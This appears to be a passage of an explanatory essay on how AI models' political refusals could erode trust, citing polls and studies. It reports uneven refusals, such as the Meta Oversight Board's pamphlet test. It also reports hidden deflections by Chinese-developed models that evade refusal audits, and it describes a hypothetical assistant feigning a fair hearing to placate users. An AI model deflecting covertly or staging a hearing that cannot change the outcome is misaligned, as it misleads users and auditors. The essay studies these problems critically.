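In written comments on Kim's loan, 44 of Yurrita and colleagues' 267 participants discussed the advantages or drawbacks of a standard process that treats everyone equally, while 17 said that individual circumstances sometimes matter. Some wanted a person to handle borderline cases. A bank can at least verify Kim's income, so her circumstances are easier to check than anything Joel can type.

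The conflict is smaller if the assistant responds to new information and ignores repetition. Anthropic asks Claude to treat its responses as policies for everyone who might send the same message. The same idea can apply to a whole conversation. If the assistant would write a leaflet for any user who says a named organization will sign it, that explanation should change the answer whether it comes from Joel or Dana, but repeated pleading should not. They may still get different responses, but only because they told the assistant different things.

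That is still unfair to a user who doesn't know which facts matter, so the assistant should name them in the refusal, for example by saying "I can write this if an organization will put its name on it." Dana then doesn't need to be good at arguing. This makes it easier to lie, but a false claim about who will sign a leaflet does limited damage. With a request for help with a weapon, the damage could be enormous, and the assistant should say plainly from the start that no explanation will change its answer, so that it doesn't raise the user's hopes.

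A company could test whether its assistant does this by extending matched-pair tests beyond the first response. Researchers would send requests for both leaflets, follow each refusal with the same explanation or the same bare complaint, and count how often the assistant changes its answer. A test that stops at the refusal would miss an assistant that refuses both sides equally at first but then gives way to one side more often.

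None of this helps if Joel's real objection is to the rule on campaign leaflets. Only a report to the company can change the rule, and that route is the least likely to get him a reply. Even without answering each report, the company could publish how many people complained about the rule, what they argued, and why it kept or changed the rule. Joel could then see whether complaints like his ever make a difference.

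## How refusals could cause a collapse of trust

The company has so far lost only one user's goodwill over a badly handled refusal. It could lose much more if Joel posts the refusal online and people at other churches see it. A trust collapse is a rapid loss of trust within a group, after which fair conduct no longer restores it. Refusals might lead to a trust collapse in five steps.

| Step | In Joel's case | Evidence |
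|---|---|---|
| 1. Someone makes a refusal public | Joel posts a screenshot | Documented cases |
| 2. Someone finds the opposite request granted | A friend asks for Dana's leaflet and gets it | A documented case, but about foreign leaders |
| 3. Leaders call it bias | A politician or radio host repeats the story | Documented cases |
| 4. The group comes to expect bias | People at Joel's church assume the assistant is against them | Experiments on accusations, none on refusals |
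| 5. Members read later explanations as excuses | Joel's friends dismiss any reason the assistant gives | Mostly conjecture |

Nobody appears to have followed a group through all five steps, so the sequence as a whole is a conjecture.

### How a refusal becomes a story

Conservative media already look for refusals to write about. In *Leftist AI Models Refuse to Endorse Free Speech Week for Americans*, Ruiz (2026) criticized Anthropic's and Google's models on NewsBusters, a site run by the Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog. A month later, in *Claude Plays Dumb on Alaska’s Two Sullivans Scheme Before IPO*, Ruiz (2026) complained that Claude gave no definitive answer when asked which campaign tactic was dirtier, a Democrat endorsing a Republican or Democrats reportedly recruiting a candidate with the same name as a sitting Republican senator.

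Claude may have held back to stay out of a party dispute, but Ruiz presented this as evasion. A company could therefore be accused of bias even if its assistant refuses requests from both sides, and critics would not need to find a case where it granted the opposite request.

The clearest case of uneven refusals is a test by the Meta Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions. According to ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), the board posed as a user in Australia and asked 10 commercial models, in English, for criticism of various governments, including pamphlets and limericks. Claude wrote pamphlets against President Trump and King Charles but declined to write them against Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader. The models were much more willing to criticize authorities in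 countries such as Chile and Japan than in countries that punish such criticism.

The board could not determine the cause, but it suggested that the models might have absorbed biases from their training data, or that the companies might have weighed their legal risks. The pamphlets are very similar to Joel's leaflet, and a Saudi exile in Brisbane would have good reason to complain. But the pattern doesn't favor either American party, and nobody seems to have measured whether the study changed how much anyone trusts or uses the models.

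Commentators also connect refusals to older grievances. Kendal (2026) argues in *Claude shows the future* that AI companies can tilt politics by denying their tools to lawful groups with unpopular views. He compares this to what he describes as Facebook and Twitter's suppression of conservative speech. A reader who accepts that comparison can explain Joel's screenshot the same way.

Many accusations of bias don't involve refusals, though. In a Fox News report, one critic complains that chatbots rely too heavily on left-wing media, and the report mentions OpenAI and Anthropic executives' ties to the Democratic Party. Stories like this could lead Joel's church to expect chatbots to be biased, even if its members never hear about a refusal.

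### What an accusation does

Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison tested the effect of such accusations directly in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. They recruited 2,144 Americans who believed at least one of six economic claims that most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT then tried to change each person's mind in a three-round conversation.

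Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw no message, and a quarter read that AI systems can be biased, with no party named. Another quarter read that ChatGPT's training data favored the party they opposed. The last quarter read this too, along with facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans read that he had donated to Democrats and saw a photo of him with Nancy Pelosi, while Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and saw a photo of him with Trump. The photos and the facts about Altman were genuine, so a critic can make the same company look hostile to either party without lying.

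| Message before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the mistaken claim (scale from 0 to 4) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.20 |
| ChatGPT favors the other party | 0.93 |
| The same, with facts about Altman | 0.86 |

The longer message made ChatGPT 28% less persuasive and reduced the share of people who completely gave up the mistaken claim from 34% to 22%. The general warning about bias had no detectable effect, which suggests that a company can admit its assistant is imperfect without making it much less persuasive. People seem to have minded only a bias against their own side.

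The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, or between strong and weak partisans. If Dana hears that the company has sided with Trump, she may become as resistant as Joel.

This is good evidence that accusations weaken an assistant's influence, but weaker evidence for the last step in the sequence. An explanation for a refusal is also an attempt to persuade, so Joel might resist it the way participants resisted the economic arguments. But nobody in the experiment received a refusal, and people who read the longer message wrote more and argued more rather than dismissing what ChatGPT wrote. If Joel argues with the assistant, it at least has a chance to answer him.

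The effects also fell far short of a collapse. ChatGPT kept nearly three-quarters of its persuasive power, and people's general trust in chatbots fell by only a tenth of a standard deviation. DiGiuseppe and Robison studied a single short conversation, so they don't know whether the damage fades over time or grows with repeated accusations.

OpenAI explained its own test results by saying that its models showed the most bias on emotionally charged prompts. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a project of the Media Research Center, replied that it had found bias with entirely neutral prompts. One asked whether Republicans or Democrats were more responsible for that year's government shutdown, but it required a one-word answer, so the model couldn't give both sides. The group welcomed OpenAI's admission that ChatGPT could be biased but thought the company's definition of bias was too narrow. These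 critics were still listening to OpenAI, since they disputed its explanation with examples.

A fair hearing might also interrupt the sequence. In their second experiment, van Prooijen and colleagues found that people reacted worst when the experimenter had expressed attitudes in favor of another participant, but only if those people had no chance to give their own opinion. This is more hopeful than Ståhl and colleagues' finding, though the two teams measured different reactions.

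### Refusals or party politics?

Opinions of AI companies have split along party lines, but refusals don't easily explain the direction of the split. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of the most visible companies in the United States, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026.

Democrats now think less of OpenAI than Republicans do. If refusals had caused the split, we would expect Republicans to have turned against the company, because both parties tend to think that chatbots lean left. The gap also widened for Nvidia, which makes chips and is not known for refusing political requests.

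Party politics is a better explanation. The Washington Times (2026) links the change to the arrival of an administration that favors AI and deregulation. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, found a similar shift in opinions of the government, apparently because people in each party judged the regulator by who was president. Between 2024 and 2026, the share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose by 20 points to 74% among Democrats.

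In the same survey, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans were not confident that US companies would develop AI responsibly. Two years earlier, the parties had not differed meaningfully on this question.

Anthropic is an exception. In 2026 it angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. This refusal was much more public than Joel's, yet Anthropic's reputation differed by only 1 point between Republicans and Democrats. It ranked 15th overall, while OpenAI ranked 68th. Many Republicans may have accepted the company's reasons, or they may not have followed the dispute. Either way, a company can refuse publicly without losing one party's support.

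Neither poll included a question about refusals, so we can't rule out that refusals had some effect. Results by party would also not show a loss of trust among, say, members of conservative churches if other Republicans grew more favorable at the same time.

### Refusals that an audit misses

A company accused of bias might publish figures showing that its assistant refuses both sides equally often. These figures could be accurate but still misleading if the assistant also avoids requests without openly declining them. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in Chinese models.

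Researchers sent ten models requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity. Each request had a version set in China, one in a foreign democracy and one in a fictional place, and only the city names and the word for the government differed. When the requests were in English, the four main Chinese-developed models openly refused 86% of those set in China and 24% of those set in a foreign democracy. Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for organizing a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it declined and pointed the user to official channels. The American models showed a smaller gap, refusing 23% of the requests set in China and none of those set in a foreign democracy.

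Liu and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the Chinese-developed models in Chinese. Deflections, in which a model sends users to official channels or gives a heavily qualified answer without openly refusing, made up 23% of the political answers, compared with 2% in English. An audit that counted only open refusals would have missed them and made the models look more helpful than they were. AI reviewers classified the responses, and the Chinese-language figures are preliminary.

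The same could happen with leaflets. Suppose an assistant openly refuses 10% of requests like Dana's and 10% of those like Joel's, but deflects another 2% of hers and 25% of his. An audit of open refusals would find no gap, although the assistant withholds help from Joel's side 35% of the time and from Dana's 12%.

Deflection may protect a company for a while, because people are less likely to share a screenshot of a vague answer. But if someone later exposes the pattern, the company's published figures will look dishonest, and Joel's friends will have good reason to doubt its next explanation. This is a guess, since Liu and colleagues studied models, not users' trust in them.

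### Leaving for a politically branded assistant

People who distrust an assistant can switch to one that advertises their politics. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes tests of seven chatbots on two political quizzes, including two from conservative social media companies. One of these, Gab's Arya, gave conservative answers to almost every question. It was also unreliable. Its answers varied on 42.5% of the questions when the researchers asked each one three times, and it sometimes jumbled the letters of its answers.

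Truth Search, from Donald Trump's platform Truth Social, cited only a handful of mostly conservative outlets but still scored left of center on both quizzes. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had moved to the right on one quiz and was classed as an "establishment liberal" on the other. If Joel chooses an assistant for its politics, he may not get what he expected. The quizzes also don't measure how well each assistant would write a leaflet.

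So far there is little sign of a mass departure. In the Pew survey, at most about one in ten adults used Grok, and some of them presumably did so for reasons unrelated to politics. Gottfried and colleagues give no figures for Arya or Truth Search.

Left-wing organizers also have a boycott campaign, "QuitGPT," which DiGiuseppe and Robison attribute to political donations by AI companies and their executives, not to refusals.

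A branded assistant may disappoint its users more than a general-purpose one when it refuses. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports that people trusted AI less after talking to a chatbot that shared their party identity but disagreed with them than after talking to one that agreed. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. If the result holds for refusals, Joel would feel more let down by a conservative assistant that declined his leaflet than by ChatGPT doing the same.

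Leaving could also make distrust permanent. Joel may notice that the assistant has started to treat both sides alike if he keeps using it, but once he leaves, he will probably hear about it only from people who share his suspicions. The company could then behave perfectly and still not win him back, which distinguishes a collapse from an ordinary loss of trust.

Brookings suggests that training models to decline certain political prompts may help. That might keep the models from taking sides, but it would also give people like Joel more refusals to post.

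### When people trust a procedure too much

A company that fears a collapse of trust has a strong reason to make its refusals look fair, whether or not they are. MacCoun warns that authorities can easily distract people from unfair outcomes by appearing to respect them and hear them out.

MacCoun gives an example from a lawsuit. The lawyers had agreed on a settlement without their clients, but one worried that his client would reject it because she wanted her day in court. The judge put on his robe, led her into an empty courtroom and had her tell her story from the witness chair. She then accepted the settlement. Another time, an insurance executive asked MacCoun and a colleague how to make meetings with claims adjusters more formal, so that fewer customers would contest their claims.

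An assistant could do the same to Joel by asking about his church and restating his argument generously, all to reconcile him to a rule that favors Dana. MacCoun also cites the sociologist Erving Goffman, who described how con artists calm their victims by offering them a lesser status to make up for what they have lost. A summary of the abortion debate could be useful to Joel, or it could merely placate him in the same way.

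The danger is greatest when the authority conceals that a hearing cannot change the decision. Lind, Kanfer and Earley found that students valued speaking even when they knew it was too late to affect the outcome. They expected people to be even easier to mislead if the decision maker hid that it was too late.

Published rules and outside tests are the best answer to this warning. If the rule is public, Joel can see what the assistant is supposed to do, and outsiders can run matched-pair tests to find out whether it does. MacCoun similarly recommends that researchers check whether the signs of a fair procedure match how an authority actually reaches its decisions.

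These safeguards are incomplete. Brookings notes that OpenAI and Anthropic disclose too little about their tests for outsiders to know whether anyone has audited the tests or whether a company could game them. Hall points out in *AI's Political Architecture* that there is also no shared standard for what a trustworthy assistant should do. Even a good test can't show Joel whether the rule itself is fair.

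### Signs that trust has not collapsed

Many people keep using AI from companies they distrust. The share of American adults who use ChatGPT rose from 34% in 2025 to 44% in 2026, according to Gottfried and colleagues, though a change in how Pew asked the question may explain part of this. About half of adults use a chatbot and about six in ten lack confidence in the companies, so at least one in ten must do both, and the real figure is probably much higher.

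Google's Gemini also survived a major controversy. When it produced historically inaccurate images of people such as the US Founding Fathers, conservatives accused the industry of pushing a "woke" agenda. By 2026 about a quarter of adults used Gemini, more than any other chatbot except ChatGPT. Its use might have grown faster without the controversy, and some conservatives may have stopped using it permanently.

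Continued use is not the same as trust, however. Joel may have little choice at work, where 38% of employed adults use chatbots.

A collapse in a small group could also go unnoticed in national figures. Suppose a religious community makes up 4% of adults and half of its members use ChatGPT. If all of them quit, national use would fall by only 2 percentage points, which would be hard to notice during a 10-point rise. People who avoid chatbots most often cite a lack of interest, followed by privacy and accuracy. But Pew offered only five possible reasons, and political bias was not among them, so the answers don't show how many people avoid chatbots because of it.

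Relatively few people are likely to receive a political refusal themselves. In *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, a poll of 1,892 registered voters, only 15% planned to get political information from chatbots. This limits the direct damage from refusals, but accusations of bias also reach people who have never asked an assistant about politics.

People who suspect bias still respond to what an assistant writes, which is the best evidence against a collapse of trust. In the study of slant that Harrison describes, Republicans were the more suspicious party, but they also noticed the improvement most when the models became more neutral. That would be unlikely if they had made up their minds for good.
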